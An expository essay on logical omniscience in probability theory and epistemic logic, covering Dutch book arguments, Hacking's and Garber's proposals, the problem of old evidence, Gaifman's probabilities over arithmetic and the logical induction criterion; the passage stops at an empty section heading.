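# Logical Induction and the Academic Literature on Logical Omniscience

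## What is logical omniscience, and why does probability theory require it?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows, or is certain of, every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. Standard probability theory makes this assumption about degrees of belief, and standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, makes it about knowledge. No human meets this standard, and since 1950 philosophers, logicians, computer scientists and economists have looked for theories of reasonable belief that don't assume logical omniscience. One attempt is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, often reaching good estimates well before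 it could check the statements directly.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that reasoning alone could settle. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire and runs a program the observer knows. She may still fail to predict the output for one of two reasons. A coin toss she did not see may have determined the input, or she may have all the information but not have worked out what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking harder would settle the question about the digit without any new observation, but it would not tell her how the coin fell.

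Most people asked to bet on a distant digit of π would treat all ten digits as equally likely. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1950) agreed that it is natural, at least for betting purposes, to give a probability of about 1/10 to the statement that the millionth figure of π is a 7. But he admitted that his own theory of probability, like most others, forces us to reject this judgement.

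### What the axioms demand

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms written in a formal language, and its theorems are the sentences that can be derived from those axioms in a finite number of mechanical steps. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms specify how adding one, addition and multiplication behave, and they allow proof by induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it). From these axioms one can prove that 1+1=2. One can also prove what any particular digit of π is, though the proof is far longer, because the record of a finished calculation can be turned into a proof.

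A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. The orthodox view is that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability, which Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states for logical truths as follows:

- Any logical truth has probability 1.
- No statement has a negative probability.
- If logic rules out A and B both being true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

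Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. For sentences of arithmetic, researchers usually extend the first axiom to every theorem of the background theory, so "1+1=2" also gets probability 1.

Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) equals the probability of "A or not-B", which cannot exceed 1. Since B and not-B exclude each other and one of them must hold, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Substituting gives P(A) ≤ P(B), so nobody may be more confident of a statement than of anything it entails.

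Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then "if 1+1=2, then φ" is a theorem, and so, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and φ must get probability 0. The natural answer of 1/10 is therefore wrong in both cases. Only 0 and 1 are permitted, and a person has to calculate the digit to know which to adopt.

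Probability theory constrains one's credence in φ even though arithmetic arguably isn't logic and nobody has to be certain of Peano's axioms. The derivation of a single digit uses only finitely many axioms, and the conjunction of those axioms entails φ by pure logic. One's credence in φ must therefore be at least as high as one's credence in the conjunction, whether or not one has seen the derivation. Equivalent statements raise the same difficulty, since each entails the other and both must therefore get the same credence. Dogramaci asks whether mathematicians were irrational to give different credences to the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma before anyone had proved them equivalent (given the other usual axioms of set theory). It is hard to believe that they were irrational.

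Weakening the first axiom doesn't help either. The weakest version in use covers only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, which anyone can check with a truth table. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) imagines a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and meets Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". She understands every symbol. Surely she is not irrational to be less than certain when she starts the table, or to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

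Her table has four rows because the formula has two letters. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, so one with a hundred letters needs more than 10³⁰. Computer scientists usually count a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the input. If that power is the square, an input of length 100 takes at most 10,000 steps. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that recognises every tautology. Once a language contains "every" and "some", no mechanical procedure, however slow, can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

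This extravagant demand survived for so long partly because it did no harm in the cases people first cared about. Pettigrew gives the example of someone weighing two hypotheses about the bias of a coin on the evidence of twenty tosses. The possible results are easy to list and their logical relations are obvious, so it seems quite reasonable to insist that a person who is sure the first toss wasn't heads should be sure it was tails.

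Good proposed weakening his original axiom so that equivalent statements must have equal probabilities only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs containing a contradiction then becomes unreasonable when someone discovers the contradiction, whereas under the original axiom it was unreasonable all along. Good thought the rest of the theory could be developed much as before, though he did not do this. He also gave a practical reason for the change, which was that chess players and applied mathematicians constantly save time by assuming a theorem because they consider it very likely. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to this book.

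### The Dutch book argument

Anyone who wants to weaken the axioms must also answer an argument for them that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and links credences to bets. According to this argument, if your credence in a statement is 0.6, you should regard 60 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by your credences but together lose you money whatever happens.

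Suppose you give credence 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain tomorrow. A bookie sells you a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. You spend $1.20 and get $1 back, so you lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If your credences were both 0.3, the bookie would buy both tickets from you for a total of 60 cents and collect $1, so you would lose 40 cents. You avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

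The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this sort for violations of each axiom. It also reports a converse theorem, that if your betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees you a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. The conclusion drawn from the two results is that credences ought to be coherent.

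If you give φ, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a credence of 0.1 and its negation 0.9, the numbers add up and the bookie who beat you on the weather can't exploit them. But suppose another bookie has computed the digit and found a 7. She offers you 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. The price matches your credence, so you sell, and you lose 90 cents in every situation that arithmetic allows. If she had found a 4, she would have sold you the same ticket for 10 cents, and you would have been certain to lose the 10 cents. Either way, she needs only one logical fact that you lack. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this observation to Ellery Eells, who made it in 1990. To be safe from every such bookie, you would have to know all the theorems.

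It is much less clear whether losing to the π bookie makes you irrational. The weather bettor could have foreseen his loss by adding two numbers, but you could not have foreseen yours that way. To you, the π bookie looks just like a bookie who peeked at a coin before taking your bet, and nobody thinks it irrational to lose to a cheat. The argument relies on the fact that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different.

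The Dutch book argument therefore depends on what counts as a "sure" loss. If it means a loss that is logically or mathematically inevitable, the argument requires full coherence, including logical omniscience, but it also implies that people are irrational for failing to avoid losses they had no way to foresee. If it means a loss that someone could foresee, an agent may give positive probability to a necessary falsehood without exposing herself to a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books notes. Ian Hacking took roughly this second approach in 1967, counting only the outcomes that the agent has not yet ruled out.

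The same entry has a case that I find more damaging to the classical version, because it separates good betting from good belief.

Suppose someone must post odds on a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. If she posts 0.5, a bookie who knows which it is is certain to win half the stake from her, whereas if she posts 0 or 1, she may guess correctly and lose nothing. Yet 0.5 may fit her evidence, while a confident guess in either direction would not.

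James Joyce's newer argument for the axioms appeals to accuracy instead of money. It counts credences as irrational if some alternative set is guaranteed to be closer to the truth. If the digit is a 7, a credence of 1 in φ is closer to the truth than 0.1 in every logically possible world, so a credence of 0.1 is irrational by this standard. Pettigrew observes that both arguments compare options across a set of possible worlds, and yield omniscience only because that set excludes logically impossible worlds. Dogramaci argues more bluntly that an accurate attitude and a rational one are different things, and that a person who is unaware of any proof of Fermat's last theorem is not rational to believe it, however accurate the belief would be.

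### Knowledge and its consequences

Epistemic logic also leads to logical omniscience, without using probabilities. In its usual semantics, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an agent knows that p if p is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. Standard systems contain two principles about knowledge. Under the necessitation rule, if p is a theorem, so is "the agent knows that p". Under the distribution axiom, an agent who knows that p, and knows that if p then q, also knows that q.

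The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out how these combine. Suppose the agent knows that p, and suppose "if p then q" is a theorem. By necessitation, the agent knows that if p then q. By distribution, the agent knows that q. Nothing in the derivation depends on how long the proof of "if p then q" is, so knowledge is closed under logical consequence: whatever follows from what the agent knows, the agent knows too. The picture of worlds explains why. Every world in the model obeys the laws of logic, so every world where p is true is one where q is true, and there is nowhere to put a person who knows p and still wonders about q. (Some later logicians made room for her by adding impossible worlds, at which the laws of logic may fail.)

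In probability theory, necessitation corresponds to the axiom that logical truths have probability 1, and distribution corresponds to the fact that if p and "if p then q" both have probability 1, then so does q. Probability theory also constrains partial belief, so anyone with a credence of 0.7 in p must have a credence of at least 0.7 in everything p entails.

People are not logically omniscient, and Hintikka knew it. He wrote in the same book that we cannot infer that someone knows q just because he knows p and p entails q, since he may not see the entailment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a simple counterexample. Every statement entails every theorem of logic, so if people knew everything that follows from what they know, anyone who knows that today is Tuesday would also know complicated theorems she has never heard of and could not understand.

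### Three questions for a replacement

Authors who give up omniscience have not all been working on the same problem, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

It is difficult to say which credences a logically ignorant person may hold at a given moment, because the rule must permit her ignorance without permitting every set of credences. Good's modified axiom is one answer. It requires her to give two statements the same credence once she has seen that they are equivalent, but not before.

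The standard Bayesian rule for learning can't describe how an agent's credences should change as she reasons. On learning E, a Bayesian moves her credence in a hypothesis H to the conditional probability P(H and E)/P(E). But if E is a theorem, a coherent agent already has P(E) = 1, and P(H and E) is just P(H), so proving E could never change any of her credences. Pettigrew therefore treats logical learning as a subject that needs its own norms. Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that the theory also leaves out the time and effort that reasoning takes.

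Good's modified axiom does little to distinguish good guesses from bad ones before a proof exists. Someone who has done no calculations may give probability 1/10 to the millionth digit being a 7, but she may also give it 0.9, because she has seen nothing that rules this out. Clearly 1/10 is the better guess, and we would like a theory that explains why. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about Hacking and others, who relax the coherence requirements until someone has proved the relevant implication but don't say what the probabilities should be before then.

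*Logical Induction* drops the requirement that the agent be protected from every bookie who happens to know a theorem. It requires only that no betting strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time be able to win without limit while risking a limited amount. A bookie who has looked up one digit of π may still take the agent's 90 cents, but a bookie with an efficient method for predicting the digits must not be able to keep winning such bets forever.

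Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a market that opens every day. A computable procedure, the deductive process, releases a growing list of theorems day by day. Each day the reasoner's credences serve as prices for tickets, or shares, that pay $1 if a sentence is true. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares, and it exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner, and a logical inductor is a computable sequence of credences that meets it.

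## Did Hacking and Garber already make room for uncertainty about logic?

I. J. Good thought that equivalent statements need equal probabilities only once someone has seen that they are equivalent. If so, thinking alone can change a probability. In papers from the 1960s and 1970s, he called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". One of the papers is about computer chess, which suits the idea well because a player who looks two moves deeper can revise her estimate of winning even though no piece has moved.

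Good never developed this systematically. Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, turned it into a rule so that he could test it. When someone learns that a theory entails a prediction, she must become certain of the prediction conditional on the theory. She must then adjust her other credences until they are as coherent as her grasp of logic allows.

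Suppose a scientist has credence 0.4 in a theory and 0.2 in the conjunction of the theory and a prediction. Once she derives the prediction from the theory, the two credences must be equal. She can lower her credence in the theory to 0.2, raise her credence in the conjunction to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6. Good's rule allows all of these, so it gives her very little guidance. Garber also disliked treating coherence as a goal for the end of inquiry, because we could then infer almost nothing about a reasonable person's credences today from the theorems of probability theory.

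### Hacking's personal possibilities

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) keeps a standard for the present moment but makes it easier to meet by changing what counts as a sure loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible case, so the Dutch book argument depends on which cases we list. Pettigrew points out that listing only the actual world would be silly, since every losing bet would then be irrational. Listing all the logically possible worlds is less strict, but it still requires logical omniscience.

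Hacking's list contains whatever is personally possible for the bettor, which means roughly whatever she doesn't know to be false. Reasoning shortens this list just as observation does. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. That world is personally possible for her until she follows the proof.

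Hacking did not assume that people draw even one-step conclusions. Suppose a woman knows that the library closes at noon on public holidays and that today is a public holiday, yet at three o'clock she sets off to return a book. She understands modus ponens, the rule that takes us from p and "if p then q" to q, but she hasn't put the two facts together. In Hacking's view, she knows p and "if p then q" but does not yet know q, and it remains personally possible for her that the library is open.

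Dogramaci restates the proposal as a change to the probability axioms. You must give a logical truth probability 1 only if you know it is one, and you must add the probabilities of two statements only if you know they exclude each other.

The person who gives credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain still fails this test, because he knows that exactly one will happen. But the person who sells the π bookie a ticket for 10 cents passes, because her list includes cases where the digit is not a 7. Garber agreed that she should pass. He thought that not knowing the least prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

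Like Good's modified axiom, though, the test would also allow her a credence of 0.9 in a 7, provided she gave the other nine digits 0.1 between them. Garber had other complaints. He thought that tying coherence to a person's knowledge of logic would sacrifice too much of the mathematics of probability, and he did not want a notion as contested as knowledge inside a theory of credence. (Pettigrew, who has since extended Hacking's approach to cover learning, avoids the notion: for him a world is possible for someone until her experience or thinking has ruled it out.)

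### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers could treat ignorance of distant digits as a marginal case, and many accepted logical omniscience as a harmless idealisation. This became harder after Clark Glymour (1980) argued in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that Bayesians could not account for some of the best-known arguments in the history of science.

One of them concerns Mercury, whose perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian gravity can explain. Astronomers had established this more than half a century before 1915, when Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity on the ground that it explained the advance. Newton had likewise argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established.

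Let T be Einstein's theory and E the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Einstein already knew E, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | T), the probability of E on the assumption that T is true, is also 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

If we are already certain of the evidence E, conditioning on it does not change our credence in the theory T. This is the problem of old evidence. Being slightly less than certain of E does not help much. Richard Jeffrey proved in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) that conditioning on E can hardly change our credence in T if E is nearly certain. With a credence of 0.99 in E, the change is at most 0.01.

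Garber treated it as a separate puzzle why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for general relativity when it no longer raises a physicist's confidence in the theory. He suggested we mean that the orbit would have raised our credence in the theory if we had not already known about it. Ellery Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, thought this hopeless as a general account. Knowing the evidence might once have saved a scientist's life, so that without that knowledge he would be dead and have no credence to raise.

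Eells instead counted E as evidence for T, for a given person, if learning E raised her credence in T at the time. He noticed that this makes evidence depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose her credence in T starts at 0.5, and would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E first raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning it after F lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8. Brian Skyrms suggested removing this dependence by comparing her credence in T given all her evidence with her credence in T given all of it except E. In this example, E then counts against T in either order, since 0.8 is less than 0.9.

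None of this explains what happened in 1915. Einstein's confidence rose, and E can't have raised it because he already knew E. According to Garber, the mathematical discovery that T accounts for E raised it. A logically omniscient Einstein could not have made this discovery, because he would have seen every consequence of his equations as soon as he wrote them down. His initial credence in T would already have reflected its success with Mercury. So Bayesians need an account of learning logical facts if they want an adequate account of empirical science.

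The Bayesian answer is sometimes right. If someone builds a theory specifically to yield E, and knows from the start that it will, being reminded that it does should not increase her confidence in the theory. Garber and Eells both accept this.

Good's rule fails here too, but for a different reason. When a person learns that T entails E, the rule requires them to set P(E | T) to 1. But if E is old evidence, P(E | T) is already 1, so the rule changes no credences, and Einstein's discovery does not raise his credence in T.

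### Garber's new sentences

Garber wanted people to learn "T entails E" the way Bayesians say they learn the result of an experiment, by moving their credence in T to P(T | T entails E). This works only if "T entails E" starts with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, which coherence seemed to forbid.

Garber's solution to this problem begins with a view of what Bayesian theory is for. Some of its defenders, such as Rudolf Carnap, imagined a learning machine whose language could express every hypothesis and all of mathematics. For such a machine, the possible states of the world are the logically possible ones, so it has to be logically omniscient. Garber compared the theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for her present problem. In the calculator, T and E are unanalysed letters, like those in a truth table. The scientist uses their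 meanings to choose her initial credences, but the calculator does not contain those meanings.

Garber then added a new letter, A ⊢ B, for every pair of sentences A and B built out of the original letters with "and", "or" and "not". The scientist reads this letter as "A entails B". The possible states of the world are now all the ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the old and new letters. In some of these states, A ⊢ B is false even though A entails B. The scientist therefore doesn't lose in every state if she bets against A ⊢ B, and she can give it any credence without exposing herself to a Dutch book.

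So far the new letters could mean anything. Garber gave them some logical content by imposing a condition that he called (K*):

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

(K*) rules out giving any credence to a state where A is true, A entails B and B is false. Anyone certain of A and of A ⊢ B must therefore be certain of B, so (K*) builds in modus ponens. Garber is stricter here than Hacking, who would excuse the woman on her way to the library from this requirement. (K*) also implies that if you become certain that A entails two statements that contradict each other, your credence in A must fall to 0.

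Garber proved that (K*) doesn't bring omniscience back. Some credence function obeys the probability axioms and (K*) and gives every new letter A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, unless A is a tautology and B a contradiction, in which case it must give the letter 0.

The proof is short, but the credences it produces are very odd. For an ordinary sentence A, Garber lets the letter A ⊢ B behave as if it meant "not A". Then A and A ⊢ B are never true together, so both sides of (K*) are 0 and the condition holds trivially. If someone with these credences learned that A entails anything, they would conclude that A is false. The theorem shows that uncertainty about entailment is consistent with the axioms, but we need different credences to explain Einstein's case.

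A further theorem of Garber's provides them. Suppose E is not a contradiction, and truth tables alone do not show that T rules out E or that E entails T. Then, for any starting credences for T and T ⊢ E strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many credence functions have those values, satisfy (K*), give E probability 1, and make P(T | T ⊢ E) greater than P(T).

The first column of the table is his own numerical example, and the other two are variations on it. In all three, the physicist is certain of E and gives credence 0.4 to T and 0.4 to "T entails E".

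| | Garber's example | T and the entailment independent | Entailment likelier if T is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, T entails E | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| T true, T does not entail E | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| T false, T entails E | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| T false, T does not entail E | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Credence in T before the derivation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Credence in T after the derivation | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

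In Garber's example the physicist learns nothing new about Mercury, but she works through the mathematics and finds that T does entail E. She discards the two rows where it does not. The remaining rows had a total credence of 0.40, of which 0.30 belonged to the row where T is true, so her new credence in T is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

The same discovery leaves the probability of T unchanged in the middle column and lowers it in the last. Garber knew this could happen and gave the exact condition. Learning that T entails E raises the probability of T if and only if you thought the entailment more likely given that T is true than given that it is false. These two conditional probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17 in his example, and 0.25 and 0.50 in the last column.

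### What the construction leaves out

Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth-table tautology in the enlarged language. Pettigrew's first-year student, who is unsure of Peirce's law until she has finished its truth table, is therefore still irrational on this theory. Garber thought this requirement fell far short of omniscience, since the entailments that interest scientists usually depend on "every" and "some", and truth tables can't reveal those. That defence is reasonable for his purposes, but nobody can check the longer tautologies, so he has not described a reasoner with realistic limits.

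It is also odd that the agent must be certain of "if T then E" when T entails E by truth tables alone, but may still doubt T ⊢ E. Garber replied that these are different claims, because the conditional can be true without being a logical truth. He offered anyone uncomfortable with this an optional rule that would make the agent certain of T ⊢ E in all such cases.

A more serious weakness is that little connects the letter T ⊢ E with entailment. Garber admitted in a note that (K*) would hold even if A ⊢ B meant "A and B". In the Mercury case, (K*) doesn't constrain T and E, because E is certain and adding "and E" to a sentence never changes its probability. The two sides of (K*) are therefore always equal. The first column of the table would be the same if the letter meant "a respected colleague believes T".

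With (K*) alone, a person can be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet doubt that A entails C. Garber considered requiring her to respect such chains, but observed that every condition of this kind further restricts her beliefs and moves her back towards omniscience. His language also cannot express that one entailment entails another, because A and B may not themselves contain the new letters.

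Garber proved only that a boost is possible, and later writers focused on this weakness. He admitted that he had found no illuminating description of when we should expect a boost. Glymour had already complained that Bayesians can reproduce almost any scientific inference by choosing suitable credences, and that "we learn nothing from this agreement". Garber had shown him the proposal before Glymour's book came out. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the interesting task was to say what kind of connection it must be. He found the resulting rise in someone's credence the least interesting part. The table tends to support him, since all three columns obey Garber's rules and differ only in their initial credences.

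### When should the discovery raise the theory?

Jeffrey tried to say when the boost should occur. His paper appeared alongside Garber's in a volume edited by John Earman, and Ilkka Niiniluoto made a similar proposal the same year. Jeffrey's example is Newton and the tides. He doubted that Newton knew the detailed facts about the tides when formulating his theory of gravity. But Newton surely thought that the theory, if true, should yield the truth about the tides, whatever that was.

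David Lewis pointed out to Jeffrey what follows from this. Suppose Newton is sure that his theory entails some specific account of the tides, but not sure that it entails the true one. If the theory is true, the account must be right, because everything a true theory entails is true. If the theory is false, the account may be wrong. So Newton's credence in the theory must rise when he learns that the account is right. For example, suppose his initial credence in the theory is 0.3, and there is a 0.2 chance that the theory would get the tides right even if it were false. The probability that it gets them right is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and when Newton learns that it does, his credence in the theory rises to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68.

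This improves on Garber because it derives the boost from an attitude that scientists plausibly have, but it doesn't cover a scientist who is surprised to find that her theory has any consequences for the tides. With help from John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey extended the result to her. Her theory gains support when she learns that it entails the truth about a subject, unless she was already sure that it entailed nothing false about the subject, or unless learning only that it entails something about the subject would make her doubt the theory. Jeffrey's example of the second exception is a theory of acupuncture that turns out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift. We should suspect that such a theory contradicts itself and therefore entails everything.

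Eells, who wrote about old evidence in 1985 and 1990, saw Garber's and Jeffrey's papers as two halves of one strategy. Garber explained how someone can be uncertain about an entailment but offered little argument that learning it should raise the theory's probability, which was Jeffrey's focus. Neither specified which relation between theory and evidence the scientist discovers. Eells did not blame them for this, since the relation may differ from case to case. He thought the general idea was sound but that neither man had developed it adequately.

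A theory may explain a fact without strictly entailing it. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, offered more general solutions in which the scientist learns that the theory explains the evidence, and the explanation may be inductive. Sprenger also aimed to combine earlier approaches under weaker assumptions. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

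Colin Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argued that no solution of Garber's type can work, including Hartmann and Fitelson's. He also argued that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists, as Roger Rosenkrantz had maintained earlier. Even if Howson is right about Mercury, and Bayesians therefore have one less reason to model logical discovery, they would still lack a model of how people change their minds when they discover logical facts.

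### Changing the cases or limiting the bettor

Eells thought Bayesians needed weaker versions of the probability axioms whether or not Glymour's problem had a solution, because no scientist's credences reflect all the logical facts that the usual axioms require them to. But the ordinary Dutch book argument supports the usual axioms, so anyone who weakens them also needs a weaker Dutch book test.

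Hacking and Garber both weaken the test by adding cases that mathematics excludes. The bettor can then say that she might have won. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it mainly by limiting her opponents, since only a polynomial-time trader who makes unlimited profits at limited risk counts against her. (Their test also has something of Hacking's idea in it, since it values a trader's shares in every case that truth tables and the theorems released so far leave open.)

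These tests give different results in simple cases. Suppose someone gives credence 0.9 to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for every large n, and never computes any of the digits. She passes Hacking's test. But if no efficient program can predict the digits, a logical inductor would have to move its credences towards 1/10, since otherwise a simple trader could keep selling it overpriced tickets.

Suppose someone assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain for only one day, then corrects herself the next morning. Her credences violate Hacking's standard on that first day. The 2016 logical induction criterion permits them, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a one-day mistake. Hacking's standard therefore applies to a person's credences at a given time, though bad guesses can easily satisfy it. The logical induction criterion rules out persistent bad guessing but places no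 firm demand on any particular day.

The same limitation affects what we can learn about old evidence from logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Glymour and Good for the point that nobody can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem without logical omniscience. They ask instead that a limited reasoner's conditional probabilities be approximately Bayesian. They don't claim to have solved the problem of old evidence. Einstein's case lies partly outside their subject because it combines an observation of Mercury with a calculation, and their paper deals only with uncertainty about logic.

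"Logical Induction" begins with a purely mathematical case that resembles the old-evidence problem, a version of which David Corfield has discussed for mathematics. Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes made it tempting to raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The paper's question is how much the proof should count. The logical induction criterion doesn't settle this for a single theorem. On the day after a logical inductor receives Zhang's result, its credence in the conjecture may rise, fall or stay the same, as in the three columns of the table, because one day's prices cannot give any trader an unlimited profit.

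## Can every sentence of arithmetic be given a sensible probability?

Garber deliberately kept his scientist's language small. Logicians had meanwhile asked what it would take to assign a probability to every sentence of a language with infinitely many sentences. Rudolf Carnap began this programme, but his language had only names and a few one-place predicates, and it could not express "every" or "some". Haim Gaifman removed this restriction in a 1964 paper. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier paper, published by Jerzy Łoś in 1955, but Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, describe Łoś's proposal as a later variant of Gaifman's.

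### Weights on models

These logicians kept coherence in full. Their basic result describes coherent assignments in terms of models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true, and within any one model each sentence is either true or false. The intended model of Peano arithmetic, called the standard model, consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the axioms also have nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus additional "numbers" larger than all of them.

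Suppose you spread a total weight of 1 over the models of a theory, and let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the models where it is true. The resulting probabilities are coherent. Theorems get probability 1 because they are true in every model, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive sentences add because the sentences are never true in the same model. The converse theorem is that every coherent assignment comes from exactly one such distribution, if we count models that make the same sentences true as one.

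Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give a short proof of the converse in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. The proof has to rule out a sequence of ever stronger sentences that have no model in common but whose probabilities never fall below, say, 0.1, since there would be no model to assign that remaining probability to. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, if no model satisfies all the sentences, some finite number of them already contradict each other, so the probability has dropped to 0 by that point.

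The arithmetical sentence Con is true if and only if no proof from Peano's axioms ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove Con. We can therefore put weight 0.9 on models where Con is true and 0.1 on models where it is false, which makes P(Con) = 0.9. In the models where Con is false, the object that plays the role of a proof of a contradiction is one of the extra "numbers", so nobody could write the proof out.

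The digits of π, by contrast, are the same in every model, because Peano arithmetic proves what each one is. Coherent probabilities can therefore express uncertainty only about what the axioms leave open, not about provable facts that someone hasn't worked out.

### The Gaifman condition

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Let F(n) be "2n + 4 is the sum of two primes", so that the conjecture becomes "for every n, F(n)". Gaifman's 1964 paper contains a condition that ties such a generalisation to its instances:

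P(for every n, F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

This is the Gaifman condition. It is natural if the ordinary numbers are the only numbers, since a generalisation is then true exactly when all its instances are. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition holds if every model we give weight to contains only the ordinary numbers. A nonstandard model contains extra numbers, so a generalisation can fail at one of them even when all its ordinary instances are true.

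The condition also makes learning from examples possible. Suppose your credence that all ravens are black is 0.2, and your credence that the first n ravens are black is 0.2 + 0.8/(n + 1), which falls towards 0.2 as the condition requires. After 9 black ravens your credence in the generalisation is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and after 99 it is 0.2/0.208, or about 0.96. If your credence in the first n ravens being black levelled off at 0.4 instead, no number of black ravens could raise your credence in the generalisation above 0.5.

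Arithmetic behaves quite differently. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic proves each instance by a calculation, so a coherent agent gives the first n instances probability 1 however large n is. The limit is 1, and the Gaifman condition forces her to be certain of the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a calculation refutes some instance, and coherence alone forces her credence down to 0. She therefore knows whether the conjecture is true without checking a single case. (Without the Gaifman condition, she could give a true but unprovable conjecture any probability at all.)

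The twin prime conjecture is one step harder, because its instances are not simple calculations. Each has the form "there is a pair of twin primes above n". If the conjecture is true, one can prove every instance by finding a pair, so by the previous argument the agent gives the conjecture probability 1. If it is false, then for some n, "no pair above n exists" is a true generalisation whose instances one can check. The agent is certain of such generalisations, as we have just seen, so she gives the conjecture probability 0.

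Repeating this argument for sentences with more and more alternations of "every" and "some" shows that only one coherent assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition. It gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the natural numbers and 0 to every other sentence. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetical sentences. So no formula of arithmetic can define this assignment, and no program can compute it or even generate approximations that converge to it.

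Mercier and colleagues then drop the condition and ask how much easier the problem becomes. Suppose a program goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted. The program can't determine whether a contradiction will ever turn up, but it can proceed as if none will and revise its choices if one does. It revises its choice about any given sentence only finitely often, so its choices converge to a complete and consistent theory. That theory gives a coherent assignment of 0s and 1s, and averaging several such assignments gives values in between.

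The program never indicates which of its outputs are final. Mercier and colleagues therefore consider the result useless in practice, since nobody can tell at any stage how far the current value is from the limit. But they also prove that no program can compute a coherent P to any desired accuracy. Given such a program, one could go through the sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. At least one of them always does. The chosen sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (in Rosser's strengthened form) rules out.

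### Learning about the world with arithmetic already known

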